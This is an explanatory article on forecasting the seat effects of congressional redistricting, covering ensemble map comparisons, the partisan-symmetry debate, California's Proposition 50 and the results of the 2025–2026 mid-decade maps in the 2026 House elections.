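Redistricting disputes are usually about a choice between maps, as when Californians voted in November 2025 on whether to replace their congressional map. The most useful number for such a choice is the gap, or how many more seats a party would win under one map than under the other in the same election. Forecasters can often predict the gap more accurately than the seat total under either map, because a swing that wins a party more seats under one map usually does so under the other too.

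### Why the gap is easier to predict

A vote swing can change the gap between a map and its alternatives much less than it changes either seat total. In Kenny and colleagues' estimates for the whole House, a typical swing of 2.9 points changes a party's total by about 23 seats under the maps enacted for 2022 and by about 27 under the average of their computer-drawn alternatives, so the gap changes by only about four seats.

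For any two maps A and B, the variance of the gap is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two totals move together. An analyst who forecast the two maps separately and omitted this term would calculate the standard deviation of the gap as √(23² + 27²), or about 35 seats, instead of four.

A simulation that compares two maps should draw each election's swing once, apply it to both maps, and subtract one seat total from the other before drawing the next swing. Districts that are identical under both maps should get the same district error, so that they add nothing to the difference in seats. It is less clear how much of the error redrawn districts should share. A popular member keeps some personal support under either map, but a scandal might lose the party a seat under one map and only reduce a safe margin under the other.

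But the gap can be harder to predict than a map's own total. The thin map from the earlier example has eight districts that are 55% Republican, and the thick map has six that are 60% Republican. As the Republican statewide vote rises from 44% to 56%, the party's expected total rises by 4.3 seats on the thin map and 1.3 on the thick one. The gap changes by 3.0 seats, from 1.4 more Republican seats on the thick map to 1.6 more on the thin one. The gap is therefore easier to predict than the thin map's total but harder to predict than the thick map's. If the swing is the only source of uncertainty, the gap varies less than a map's own total only when the other map is less than twice as responsive.

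Errors in the baseline also partly cancel when two maps are compared. If the past election makes a whole state look two points too Republican, both maps look too Republican. But the errors will differ if the mapmaker used that election to draw one of the maps. In Rodden's counts for Texas, for example, the new map had fewer competitive districts than the old one based on the 2024 presidential vote, but more based on an average of elections over a longer period.

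### California's Proposition 50

California voters decided in Proposition 50 whether to replace the map drawn by the state's independent commission with one drawn by the Democratic legislature. Before the vote, the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) estimated how many of the 52 seats Democrats would win under each map in three kinds of election year.

| Votes used | Existing map | Proposition 50 map | Gap |
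|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 presidential election | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| A strong Democratic year like 2018 | 47 | 48 | 1 |
| A strong Republican year like 2014 | 36 | 43 | 7 |

The gap depends on how many close seats each map has. Under the existing map, Harris received between 45% and 55% of the vote in 13 districts, of which seven leaned Democratic and six Republican. The new map has nine such districts, of which eight lean Democratic and one Republican. In a year like 2018, Democrats could win all six of the close Republican seats on the existing map, which would raise their total from 41 to 47. Under the new map, they could win only one more close seat, which would raise their total from 47 to 48. In a bad year, Democrats could lose close seats under both maps, but they would start from a higher total under the new one.

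Across the three years, the total varies by 11 seats under the existing map and by five under the new one, and the gap between them varies by six. As with the thin and thick maps, the gap is much easier to predict than the total under the map with many close seats, here the existing one, but not easier than the total under the new map.

Given these figures, the phrase "five more seats" can mislead. Democrats held 43 seats after 2024, two more than Harris carried, because they had won two districts that Trump carried narrowly. Winning 48 in a year like 2018 would be a gain of five, but they would have won 47 under the old map, so the new lines would account for only one of those seats. PPIC expected 2026, a midterm under a Republican president, to look more like 2018 than 2014. The new map, which stays in force for three elections, was therefore likely to make the least difference in the first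 and to help Democrats more if a later one fell in a Republican year.

The figures in the table count each district as a win for the party ahead in it. Using a model that included typical electoral uncertainty, PPIC predicted fewer Democratic seats under both maps and a smaller gap between them. The change was smallest in a good Democratic year, when Democrats would still win 48 seats under the new map. In a year like 2014, they might win 38 or fewer instead of 43.

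A simplified calculation shows why uncertainty shrinks the gap. If the favorite leads 53% to 47% in every close district and all other seats are certain, then with the district error of 0.18 and no swing, the favorite has about a 72% chance of winning each close district.

| | Safe Democratic seats | Close seats leaning Democratic | Close seats leaning Republican | Simple count | Expected Democratic seats |
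|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing map | 34 | 7 | 6 | 41 | 40.7 |
| Proposition 50 map | 39 | 8 | 1 | 47 | 45.1 |

On the existing map, likely Democratic losses in the seven close seats they lead nearly balance likely gains in the six where they trail. On the new map, Democrats could lose eight close seats and gain only one, so accounting for uncertainty lowers their expected total by almost two seats. The difference in Democratic seats between the two maps therefore falls from six to about 4.3. A simple count of carried districts generally exaggerates a map's value to a party when it gives that party many narrow leads.

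### Thousands of alternatives instead of one

Comparing a new map with the old one shows the effect of the change, but the old map may itself have been a gerrymander. Forecasters can also compare the new map with an ensemble of maps that follow the state's rules. If a party wins more seats under the new map than under nearly all of the maps in the ensemble, the state's rules and where the party's voters live probably don't explain the difference.

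Kenny and colleagues used a method described by McCartan and Imai (2020), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans*. It builds each map one district at a time:

1. Represent each precinct as a point and link every pair of neighboring precincts.
2. Randomly choose a set of links that connects all the points without forming a loop.
3. Cut one link so that the precincts on one side have the right population for a district.
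4. Repeat with the remaining precincts until the map is complete.
5. Discard maps that break the population limit and weight the others, so that the final sample follows the chosen rules.

Other programs start with a complete map and change it thousands of times, usually by merging two neighboring districts and splitting them along a new line. Either way, a large sample can be misleading if the program keeps producing similar maps. McCartan and Imai tested their method on a grid of 36 imaginary precincts, small enough for a computer to list all 264,500 ways of dividing it into three contiguous districts of equal population. The vote shares in their sample closely matched those in the full list. Nobody can list every possible map of a real state, so researchers run the program several times and check that the results agree.

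If a state's rules favor one party, an ensemble of computer-drawn maps that follow those rules will also favor it, and the comparison won't reveal the advantage. Kenny and colleagues applied each state's own requirements, such as keeping counties whole. They assumed that the enacted maps complied with the Voting Rights Act and required the computer-drawn maps to match that level of compliance.

### What the 2022 maps changed

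Kenny and colleagues ran their election model on each state's enacted map and 5,000 computer-drawn alternatives. Compared with the alternatives, Republicans gained a total of 8.6 expected seats in the states where the enacted map favored them, and Democrats gained 6.2 in the states where it favored Democrats. The net Republican advantage, calculated from unrounded totals, was about 2.3 seats.

The Texas map gave Republicans about two extra seats, and Florida's gave them slightly fewer. Illinois's map gave Democrats slightly fewer than two. Some maps drawn by courts or commissions also differed from their ensembles, including those of Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Michigan, which favored Democrats. Kenny and colleagues don't call these partisan gerrymanders, because partisan officials didn't draw them.

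| | Enacted maps | Computer-drawn maps |
|---|---|---|
| Districts with a baseline between 47.5% and 52.5% | 34 | 50 |
| Seats gained for each extra point of the national vote | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| National vote Democrats need to win half the seats | 51.1% | 50.9% |

The last row shows that most of the Democrats' disadvantage comes from redistricting rules and where their voters live, since they would need more than half the vote even under the computer-drawn maps. Gerrymandering has a larger effect in the first two rows. Both parties made their own seats safer, and these changes reduced competition instead of canceling out.

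Because the enacted maps are less responsive, their advantage to Republicans also depends on the national vote. The 2.3-seat figure is an average over possible swings around a national vote that is 51.5% Democratic. Each additional point for Democrats would gain them 1.4 fewer seats under the enacted maps than under the alternatives. If seats rise roughly linearly with votes under both sets of maps, a three-point swing toward Democrats would raise the Republican advantage to six or seven seats, and a three-point swing toward Republicans would turn it into a Democratic advantage of about two. At a tied national vote, the Republican advantage would almost disappear.

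### What the published intervals mean

Kenny and colleagues' chart of these state results gives a 95% interval for each state. The interval shows how the gap between the enacted map and the computer-drawn maps varies from one computer-drawn map to another, after the model has averaged each map's seats over all future swings and district errors, so it isn't a range of likely election results. In 20 of the 44 states with more than one district, the interval excluded zero. This is good evidence that those enacted maps are unusual, but it doesn't mean that the favored party has a 95% chance of winning extra seats in the next election.

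Suppose the thin map is the enacted one and every map in the ensemble gives the same results as the thick map. Averaged over all swings, Republicans win 6.4 seats on the thin map and 5.7 on each of the others. The gap is 0.7 seats for every map in the ensemble, so the interval has zero width. Yet in an election where Republicans win 44% of the vote, they would win on average 1.4 fewer seats on the thin map than on the others.

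To show the uncertainty about an election, an analyst would have to keep the individual swings instead of averaging them. For each simulated election, the analyst would subtract the average number of seats on the computer-drawn maps from the number on the enacted map, then report the range of these differences across elections. A party could use this interval to see how much it might gain or lose, while the interval across maps helps a court decide whether a map is unusual.

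### Replaying real elections

Many ensemble studies use real past elections instead of a model of future ones. For each election, they count the districts that each party would have carried under every map, keeping the votes fixed and changing only the district lines.

*Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin* (Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly, 2017) compares the map of the state's 99-seat Assembly with 19,184 alternatives, using votes for the Assembly and other offices from 2012 to 2016. When Republicans did well, the enacted map gave them a fairly typical number of seats. When they did badly, it still gave them a number of seats in the high 50s, even in elections where their statewide vote was well below 50%. In one of these elections, they would have lost their majority under the average alternative map.

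In *Mathematically Quantifying Non-responsiveness of the 2021 Georgia Congressional Districting Plan*, Zhao, Hettle and colleagues (2022) replayed 17 statewide races from 2016 to 2020 on the enacted map and 159,997 alternatives. The Democratic vote share ranged from about 43% to 50%, but the enacted map elected nine Republicans and five Democrats every time. Only 186 of the alternative maps, or 0.12%, gave the same result in all 17 races. Replaying only one race would have missed this, because five Democratic seats was a normal result for most of the races individually. On typical alternative maps, Democrats won four to six seats with just under 47% of the vote and five to seven with slightly over 50%.

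To evaluate Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, McCartan and Imai averaged the results of six presidential and gubernatorial elections instead of replaying each one. With those averaged votes, Democrats would have won six of the 18 seats under the enacted map and eight to 12 under the alternatives. They would have won 11 under the map that the state's supreme court adopted in 2018.

Replaying past elections preserves real differences in where each party gains and loses votes. In 2012, Wisconsin's votes for the US House and the state Assembly had similar statewide totals and gave Republicans similar numbers of seats on the average alternative map. But compared with the alternatives, the enacted map's result was typical with the House votes and very unusual with the Assembly votes. A uniform swing could not produce this difference, which depends on which places supported each party.

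The main weakness of replays is that the results depend on which elections happened to take place. One of the 17 Georgia races, the 2016 US Senate contest, was an unusually lopsided Republican win. Without it, 2.1% of the alternative maps would have had the same result in every race, about 18 times as many as with it. The 17 races also came from only a few election days, as did the 14 Texas races that Decision Desk HQ used.

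Replays also don't give probabilities. Even if Republicans win nine seats in all 17 replays, they aren't certain to win nine in an election. In the model of Kenny and colleagues, Democrats should win Georgia's 12th District in about one election in six. Replays of statewide races leave out the strengths and scandals of House candidates, which cause many of the surprises. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (2025) found that 56% of its simulated maps had at least one Democratic seat when it used votes from 2022, but that share of maps is not the chance that Democrats will win a seat.

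Replaying past votes can also require modeling, because some races have only one candidate. Many Wisconsin Assembly races were uncontested, so Herschlag and colleagues used other elections to estimate the missing votes in 27% of the state's wards for 2012 and 49% for 2016. With these estimates, Republicans would have won 67 seats in 2016 under the enacted map, three more than they actually won, because three Democrats had run unopposed in places that usually voted Republican.

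The Wisconsin and Georgia studies also shifted past votes uniformly to see what would happen at other levels of support. In Wisconsin, Republicans would have kept about 60 seats as their vote fell from 51% to 48%. In Georgia, none of the 17 races had a Democratic share much above 50%, so Zhao and colleagues shifted the votes to see how the map would perform in a strong Democratic year. Analysts who prefer real elections still need hypothetical ones when no past election resembles the one they want to study.

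### The dispute over hypothetical elections

Scholars disagree about how much weight such hypothetical elections should have when judging a map. The best-known exchange began with Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2018), in *Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies*. They defend partisan symmetry, the principle that each party should win the same number of seats if it receives the same share of the vote. If S(V) is a party's share of the seats when it wins a share V of the vote, its partisan bias is:

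bias = [S(V) − (1 − S(1 − V))] ÷ 2

On the thin map, Republicans expect to win 7.3 of the ten seats with 53% of the vote, while Democrats would expect only 4.7 with the same share. The bias is (0.73 − 0.47) ÷ 2 = 0.13, so 1.3 seats would have to change hands to make the map symmetric at that vote share. Only one party can win 53% in a given election, so the analyst has to estimate how many seats the other would win with that share.

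DeFord and colleagues object that this method relies mainly on predicting votes, the least certain part of the analysis. A party can gain five points statewide in many ways, and each could produce a different number of seats. They prefer to hold a known set of votes fixed and change the district lines, using hypothetical swings as a secondary check.

Utah illustrates how a simple symmetry test can mislabel a map. Republicans won 71.55% of the state's two-party vote in the 2016 Senate race. Suppose its four districts are 48%, 77%, 79% and 82% Republican. Democrats win one seat, which appears to be the most they could get under any reasonable map. The test shifts every district about 21.5 points toward the Democrats to create a tied election. Republicans would then win three of the four seats with half the vote, so the test labels the map a Republican gerrymander. Among 100,000 computer-drawn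 maps, 5,734 had a Democratic seat, and the test mislabeled every one. A swing that large would also reduce the Republican vote to zero or below in 199 of Utah's 2,123 precincts.

Katz and his coauthors reply in *The essential role of statistical inference in evaluating electoral systems* that an analyst should measure bias near the vote shares that the parties are likely to receive, not at a tie that will probably never happen. In their imaginary state, Democrats have 10%, 15%, 20% and 55% of the vote in four districts, an average of 25%, and win one seat. Republicans with the same average would win none, assuming a uniform swing. The map therefore favors Democrats at that level of support, as common sense suggests.

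This removes the contradiction, but only by assuming an even less realistic election, in which Democrats gain 50 points. The Utah example is therefore a serious problem for symmetry tests in states that one party dominates, but much less of a problem in closely divided states or for the whole House, where either party could plausibly win 53% of the vote.

The stronger argument against ensemble analysis is that a map's fairness depends on future elections. *The essential role of statistical inference* calls the method "backward" because it treats the unknown future votes as fixed and the known map as random. The paper compares it to defending the Electoral College by showing that most other ways of dividing the country into states would have been more biased, which would not reassure people who think the existing system is unfair.

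In their response, DeFord and colleagues point out that district lines, unlike state borders, can be changed when officials choose a map. Only past votes are available then, and the parties are unlikely to agree on a sophisticated forecast. DeFord and colleagues recommend using many past elections and examining each separately, even if the analyst also calculates an average.

They also warn that mapmakers can manipulate any simple score that becomes a legal standard. One such score, the mean-median difference, is a party's median district vote share minus its average district vote share. In their Texas ensemble, maps with nearly perfect mean-median scores were more than twice as likely as maps overall to give Republicans at least 28 of 36 seats. A mapmaker could therefore choose an extreme map that passes the test.

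Katz and colleagues had already described a similar weakness in 2018. In one of their examples, a ten-district map has a perfect mean-median score, but Democrats would win six seats with 60% of the vote and Republicans would win nine with the same share. In *Rejoinder*, the last article of the exchange, Katz, King and Rosenblatt complain that the response addressed none of their corrections. They also disagree with their critics about the remedy, arguing that experts should teach judges and officials how the full methods work instead of giving them simplified ones.

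Much of the disagreement arises because analysts are asking different questions. Analysts studying whether mapmakers sought an advantage can reasonably use the votes available to the mapmakers and compare their map with others they could have drawn. Predicting how many seats a party will win requires some statistical inference, because it depends on votes that nobody has cast yet. Kenny and colleagues combine the two approaches by comparing thousands of maps and averaging each map's results over possible future elections. Their estimates still depend on the model, but an error in the size of the swing affects the enacted map and its alternatives alike, so it should distort the gap between them less than the seat totals.

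### The maps of 2025 and 2026

In Axios's national comparison, redistricting added 1.8 points to the margin by which Democrats had to outperform Harris to win a House majority. This difference doesn't depend on Democrats' standing in the polls, because the figures for the old and new maps come from the same 2024 votes. It equals 0.9 points of vote share, or about seven seats if each point is still worth 7.8 seats. This estimate falls between the five-seat drop in districts Harris would have carried and the net gain of nine seats that the mapmakers intended.

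In Texas, replaying several elections made the new map look riskier for Republicans than the 2024 presidential vote did. The Texas Tribune (2025) applied the votes from Democrat Beto O'Rourke's campaigns for senator in 2018 and governor in 2022 to the five target districts as first proposed. O'Rourke would have carried some of them and lost others narrowly. These results suggested that Republicans would gain fewer than five seats, especially in a midterm, although the map offered Democrats few new targets among the seats Republicans already held.

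Ohio's 2025 map shows how much the choice of race can matter, even among races held on the same day. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* applied the votes from the statewide races of November 2026 to the enacted map and 20,000 alternatives. Democrats won 52.6% of the vote for US Senate and carried eight of the enacted map's 15 districts, the most common result among the alternatives. They won 54.2% of the vote for governor and carried ten districts, more than on a typical alternative map.

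The same map was extreme on a test of symmetry, however. Only four of the 20,000 alternatives were less symmetric than it was, while 383 were less symmetric than the map Ohio adopted in 2021. A forecaster who used only the Senate race would have thought the map was ordinary, because its unusual features appear only at other vote shares.

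## How the forecasts fared when redrawn districts voted

Kenny and colleagues' model passed its test on the 2018 House elections, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The model had already used the 2018 results. Its baseline was also the average of the 2016 and 2020 presidential votes, so half of it came from an election held two years after the one being predicted. If a suburb had been moving toward the Democrats since 2016, the baseline already included part of that move. The test also covered only 255 of the 435 districts, and most of them had kept the same lines for several elections.

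The 2022 elections were a better test, because nearly every state had just redrawn its districts. Cook Political Report had expected the new maps alone to gain Republicans up to three seats. Its analysis after the elections, *Redistricting Didn’t Hurt and May Have Even Helped House Democrats*, found that the maps had probably helped Democrats slightly. As quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Didn’t Hurt House Democrats Overall* (2023), the analysis found that Republicans would not have won the House without their gerrymanders in Florida, Georgia, Tennessee and Texas. It also found that Democrats more than made up for these with the maps they drew in Oregon, Nevada, Illinois and New Mexico, and with North Carolina's map, which a court had imposed for that election only.

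An error of three or four seats is small for a forecast of the whole House but large for a forecast of how many seats the new maps would shift. Cook got the direction of that shift wrong in a year when the Republican majority was only a few seats. This result doesn't contradict the 2.3-seat Republican advantage that Kenny and colleagues estimated, because they compared the new maps with computer-drawn alternatives, while Cook compared them with the old maps.

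Republicans mostly tried to make their own seats safe. In the four states where Democrats drew the lines, they took the riskier course of creating as many Democratic-leaning seats as possible, and in 2022 they won 24 of the 25 seats they wanted. That election wasn't a landslide, so the results don't show how such seats would do in a very bad year for Democrats.

### What the parties expected in 2026 and what they got

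In June 2026, Republicans thought they could win up to 16 more seats from new maps and Democrats up to six, according to Lieb. Missouri's return to its old districts later cut the Republican figure to 15. These figures were the most each party hoped to gain, and they had no probabilities attached.

By the time people voted, many forecasters no longer believed the Republican figure. Cameron (2026) reports in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that, on the morning of the election, Cook rated nine of the districts Republicans had redrawn in their favor as toss-ups, leaning Democratic or likely Democratic. Republicans lost all nine, including four toss-ups. Losing all four toss-ups is only weak evidence that the ratings were wrong. The chance of it would be 1 in 16 if each were an independent, even contest, but close seats tend to fall the same way in a landslide.

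Democrats won 67.2 million votes for the House to the Republicans' 50.3 million, or 57.2% of the two-party vote. Their margin was just over 14 points of all votes, the largest for either party since 1974. They won at least 260 of the 435 seats, with runoffs still pending in two Louisiana districts on December 5. The table uses the targets listed in *Who won the redistricting war?* (Oppenheim, 2026).

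| State | Targeted seats | Targets won | Seats after the election | Change in Republican seats since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 Republican | 1 | 14 D, 24 R | −1 |
| Florida | 4 Republican | 0 | 8 D, 20 R | 0 |
| Ohio | 2 Republican | 0 | 8 D, 7 R | −3 |
| North Carolina | 1 Republican | 0 | 11 D, 3 R | −7 |
| Alabama | 1 Republican | 0 | 2 D, 5 R | 0 |
| Tennessee | 1 Republican | 1 | 1 D, 8 R | 0 |
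| Louisiana | 1 Republican | Runoff | Two runoffs | – |
| California | 5 Democratic | 5 | 48 D, 4 R | −5 |
| Utah | 1 Democratic | 1 | 1 D, 3 R | −1 |

Republicans had won two of the 14 targets decided by then, Texas's 32nd District and Tennessee's 9th. On the day after the election, Nichols (2026) had already counted only two successful pickups in *The fatal assumption behind Republicans' redistricting strategy*. Some of the misses were not very close. In Alabama, Democrat Shomari Figures held his redrawn seat with nearly 54% of the vote (News From The States, *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats*, 2026). Republicans also lost seats they already held, including seven in North Carolina and a Tennessee seat that offset their gain there.

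Many people concluded that the new maps had backfired. On election night, Hammann and Birenbaum (2026) reported in *Texas GOP's gerrymander could backfire in U.S. House races* that Texas Republicans were on course for a net loss from a map meant to gain them five seats. In *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme*, Bisognano (2026) compared the Republicans' hoped-for net gain of ten seats with a net loss of 17 in the affected states. Bisognano is president of the National Democratic Redistricting Committee, which fights Republican maps.

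The memo's total includes every seat that changed hands after 2024, whatever the cause. Republicans also lost four seats in Pennsylvania and three each in Michigan, Iowa and Colorado, none of which had a new map. In the six states with new Republican maps and final results, the party lost a net 11 of its 78 seats, or 14%. In the 41 states that kept their maps, it lost a net 29 of 125, or 23%. This comparison is crude because the two groups started with different shares of close seats, but it gives no sign that the new maps made Republican losses worse overall.

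### How unusual the swing was

The size of the national swing depends on the starting point. The next table gives the shift from three starting points to the actual Democratic share of 57.2% and compares each shift with the typical shared swing in Kenny and colleagues' model, 0.117 on the logit scale. The last column gives the model's probability of a swing toward the Democrats at least as large as the shift in that row.

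| Starting point | Democratic share | Shift in points | Shift in logits | Multiple of the typical swing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2016 and 2020, the model's own center | 51.5% | 5.7 | 0.23 | 2.0 | 1 in 40 |
| Tied national vote | 50.0% | 7.2 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 1 in 150 |
| 2024 presidential vote | 49.2% | 8.0 | 0.32 | 2.8 | 1 in 340 |

The first row is the fairest test, because it uses the center that Kenny and colleagues chose. In their model, 95% of elections swing by no more than 5.7 points in either direction, and the result fell almost exactly on the edge of that range. The second and third rows keep the same typical swing but center the forecast on a tie or on 2024, which would have made the result look close to impossible.

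The probabilities are also sensitive to the size of the typical swing, which is uncertain. If the true value were 0.16, near the top of its plausible range, a swing like the one in the first row would happen about once in 13 elections instead of once in 40.

The national House vote is only a rough measure of the swing, partly because it includes races between two candidates of the same party. Both were Democrats in California's 4th and 34th districts, and both were Republicans in the 40th. Safe districts also move by fewer points than close ones when every district's logit shifts equally, so the swing in close districts was probably a little larger than the swing in the national vote.

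Kenny and colleagues based their model on House elections since 1976, and PlanScore based its model on elections since 2011. Neither set includes a national margin as large as the one in 2026. Polls would have helped, but early ones understated the margin. Democrats led by almost six points in June. FiftyPlusOne expected the president's opponents to gain another 1.7 points after the end of July, which would have turned a lead of that size into about eight points on Election Day, six points less than the actual margin.

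### Turning the actual vote into seats

Even simple methods come close to the right number of seats once the national vote is known. Axios had calculated that Democrats needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margin by 4.9 points to win 218 seats under the new maps. They beat her margin by about 15.7 points, 10.8 more than they needed, which is equivalent to 5.4 points of vote share. Kenny and colleagues estimated that each point of vote share was worth 7.8 seats under the 2022 maps. At that rate, the extra 5.4 points would add 42 seats, for a total of 260.

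The close match is partly luck. The rate of 7.8 seats describes elections in which each party wins between 45% and 55% of the vote, and the mid-decade maps probably changed it. But the calculation suggests that the national forecast was wrong mainly about the swing. Harris would have carried 200 districts under the new maps, so a simple count of past votes was 60 seats too low.

Individual districts remain hard to predict even when the national swing is known. Before the election, the model gave Republicans an 83% chance of winning Georgia's 12th District in a typical future election. Using the actual national swing lowers this to about 50%. Republicans held all nine of their Georgia seats, including the 12th, but one district's result is little evidence of whether 50% was correct.

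### Baseline or swing in Texas

The five Texas targets can help distinguish a bad baseline from an underestimated swing. The table takes each district's vote in 2024 or 2020 and adds the national change, in logits, from that year to 2026. It doesn't account for incumbents or any swing specific to Texas.

| Texas district | Expected Democratic share from the 2024 vote | Expected Democratic share from the 2020 vote | Winner in 2026 |
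|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 48.3% | 50.4% | Democrat |
| 28th | 52.5% | 59.4% | Democrat |
| 32nd | 48.8% | 49.8% | Republican |
| 34th | 52.5% | 56.4% | Democrat |
| 35th | 52.5% | 53.9% | Democrat |

The 2020 baseline predicts all five winners correctly and the 2024 baseline predicts four. This difference is small, and the 9th and 32nd are effectively ties on the 2020 baseline because the vote shares behind the table are rounded to whole points. More importantly, either baseline would have predicted Democratic wins in the 28th, 34th and 35th districts once the 16-point change in the national margin was included, although the choice of baseline greatly affected whether those seats looked Republican before the election.

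The winners are consistent with a large swing among Hispanic voters, but also with an equal swing among all voters, so they don't show whether Hispanic voters returned to their old voting habits. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need to compare precincts that have many Hispanic voters with precincts that have few.

Historical averages did worse than either calculation. Based on Decision Desk HQ's record of earlier midterms, Democrats would have had a 37% chance in each of the 28th, 34th and 35th and about 10% in each of the other two, or 1.3 expected wins, but they won four. The record covers Republican-held seats in both good and bad years, while Democrats had incumbents in the 28th and 34th and benefited from a landslide.

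### The same swing on the old maps

To find out what the new maps changed, we need to know how many seats each party would have won under the old ones. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, made the first detailed attempt, in an article for the American Enterprise Institute six days after the election. The method takes four steps for each state:

1. For each new district, subtract the 2024 presidential margin from the 2026 House margin.
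2. Take the median of these differences as the state's swing.
3. Add that swing to the 2024 presidential margin in every old district.
4. Count the districts that each party would have carried.

This is uniform swing, run on the old lines with a swing measured on the new ones. Trende calls it a rough heuristic.

North Carolina seemed to have the clearest case of a dummymander. Its newest map was supposed to elect 11 Republicans and three Democrats, but it produced the reverse. When Trende wrote, Democrats led in ten districts, and the median swing was 17.4 points. The same swing applied to the old map also gave ten Democrats and four Republicans. The old map seems to be the one court-appointed experts drew for 2022, which elected seven members of each party that year.

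A 17.4-point change in the margin is an 8.7-point change in vote share, or about 0.35 on the logit scale. That is three times the typical shared swing of 0.117, but the two swings are measured from different baselines. The country was 2.3 points more Democratic in the baseline used by Kenny and colleagues than in 2024. Measured from their baseline, the North Carolina swing would be about 0.26, or 2.2 times the typical size.

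North Carolina's voters also didn't move much more than other Americans. The national margin changed by 15.7 points from the 2024 presidential election, and the state's swing was less than two points larger. The result there was so lopsided because many Republican seats had margins that a national landslide could overcome.

Democrats ended up with one more North Carolina seat than they had when Trende wrote. If his estimate for the old map still holds after the full count, Republicans won one seat fewer than they would have under that map. That would fit the New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), that the effort backfired in North Carolina "if only barely" and in no other state. Rakich also thinks the map may have been a dummymander, a gerrymander that backfires on the party that drew it.

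A one-seat difference could be due to chance, though. Suppose four of the old districts would have been within a point or two of a tie. Forecast errors at the district level make each of them nearly a coin flip, and the number of seats a party wins from four coin flips has a standard deviation of one.

In Texas, by contrast, the new map seems to have saved Republicans one seat, although they finished with one fewer than before. They gained the 32nd District but lost the 15th and the 23rd. Trende argues that redistricting had not weakened Republicans in either of the seats they lost, so they would probably have lost both on the old map too, and would not have had the 32nd.

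Republicans won none of the four seats that Florida's new map targeted, but the map may have protected seats they already held. Trende thinks they might have lost the 13th and 15th districts under the old lines, which made both less Republican. In Tennessee, Republicans gained the 9th District only because of the new map, but Republican Scott DesJarlais lost a seat he almost certainly would have kept under the old one.

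The two Democratic successes look smaller on this test. Applying a simple swing to California's old map gives Republicans five seats, one more than they won under the new map. Trende thinks they could have fallen to four under the old map too, in which case the new map gained Democrats nothing. Before the vote on Proposition 50, PPIC predicted that in a strong Democratic year Democrats would win 47 seats under the old map and 48 under the new one, which almost exactly matches the swing estimate and the actual result. PPIC used past votes from such a year, so it didn't have to guess the swing.

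In Utah, the strangest case, a judge replaced a map of four Republican seats with one that had a safe Democratic seat around Salt Lake City and three very Republican seats. Democrats won their seat, but the state swung so far toward them that Republicans won by fairly narrow margins in districts Trump had carried by well over 20 points. Replaying the election on the old map, which spread Salt Lake City's Democrats more evenly, suggests that Republicans could have lost three seats.

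| State | Democratic seats won | Democratic seats on the old map | Effect of the new map on Republican seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 14 | 15 | +1 |
| Florida | 8 | 8 to 10 | 0 to +2 |
| Tennessee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| California | 48 | 47 or 48 | −1 or 0 |
| Utah | 1 | 3 | +2 |

The effects in the table add up to between one and four extra Republican seats. Trende doesn't give a total, and the table leaves out Ohio, which he doesn't analyze, and Louisiana, where he expects Republicans to gain a seat after the runoffs. He finds Republicans no worse off in Alabama. Rakich compared the results with what would have happened under the 2024 maps and concluded that Republicans won several more seats under the new ones, with the clearest benefits in Texas and Florida. Despite their different methods, the analyses indicate that the new maps helped Republicans overall.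 Before the election, Kosuke Imai told Cameron that the party's results "would be worse if there were no mid-decade redistricting."

### Why the counts disagree

Counting the targeted seats a party won shows whether a map did what its designers promised. Democrats won all five seats that California's map targeted, while Republicans won none of the seats that Florida's map targeted. Replaying the election on the old lines estimates what each map changed. On that estimate, California's map gained Democrats at most one seat, while Florida's may have saved Republicans two. These results are compatible because the California targets would mostly have gone Democratic anyway, and the Florida targets stayed Democratic while the seats around them became safer for Republicans.

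The same distinction explains how Republicans could lose a seat in Texas and still benefit from the map. They could win fewer seats in 2026 than in 2024, when the national vote was very different, but more than they would have won in 2026 under the old map.

Comparing with the old map also has a weakness, because several of the old maps were already gerrymandered. The New York Times also estimated the result if every state had used maps drawn without regard to party. According to Political Wire's quotation of the Times, Democrats would have won nearly 20 more districts in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone, and might have come close to two-thirds of the House. Two-thirds is 290 seats, about 30 more than they won.

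The model of Kenny and colleagues gives a result in the same direction. If the 2.3-seat Republican advantage on the 2022 maps kept growing at the same rate with each additional point of Democratic vote share, it would reach about ten seats at 57.2%, not counting the mid-decade map changes. The New York Times's estimate is much larger. Some of the difference comes from the new maps, and some may come from extending a straight line well beyond the vote shares for which Kenny and colleagues estimated it.

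### What a replay cannot know

The candidates would have been different under the old maps. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, retired from Tennessee's 9th District because of redistricting, as did Lloyd Doggett in Texas. In California, the new lines led Ken Calvert to run against a fellow Republican, Young Kim, whom he defeated. Trende points out that incumbents might also have drawn different challengers in their old districts, including weaker ones for some who lost and stronger ones for some who won.

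The new lines also gave incumbents voters who didn't know them. If this cost Republican incumbents a point or two, the median swing on the new map already includes that loss. Applying the same swing to the old map would then understate how well Republicans would have done there, and the replay would make the new map look better for them than it was.

Turnout may have depended on the maps too. Trende mentions the argument that the Supreme Court's decision weakening the Voting Rights Act raised Black turnout in some states. Bisognano believes that the fights over redistricting raised Democratic turnout, even in states such as Indiana and South Carolina that didn't adopt new maps. If either argument is right, part of the swing was a reaction to redistricting, and the swing would have been smaller if states had kept their old districts. Analysts can't remove that effect using the 2026 results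 alone.

Some surprises had little to do with district lines. Chuck Edwards, a Republican, gave up his campaign in North Carolina's 11th District in August after the House Ethics Committee recommended a censure, and Democrats won the seat. In Texas's 23rd, Tony Gonzales had resigned in April after admitting to an affair. Republicans made their only gain outside the redrawn states in Maine's 2nd District, after the Democratic incumbent, Jared Golden, retired. Events like these could have happened under any map, but whether a party loses the seat as a result depends on how safe the seat was.

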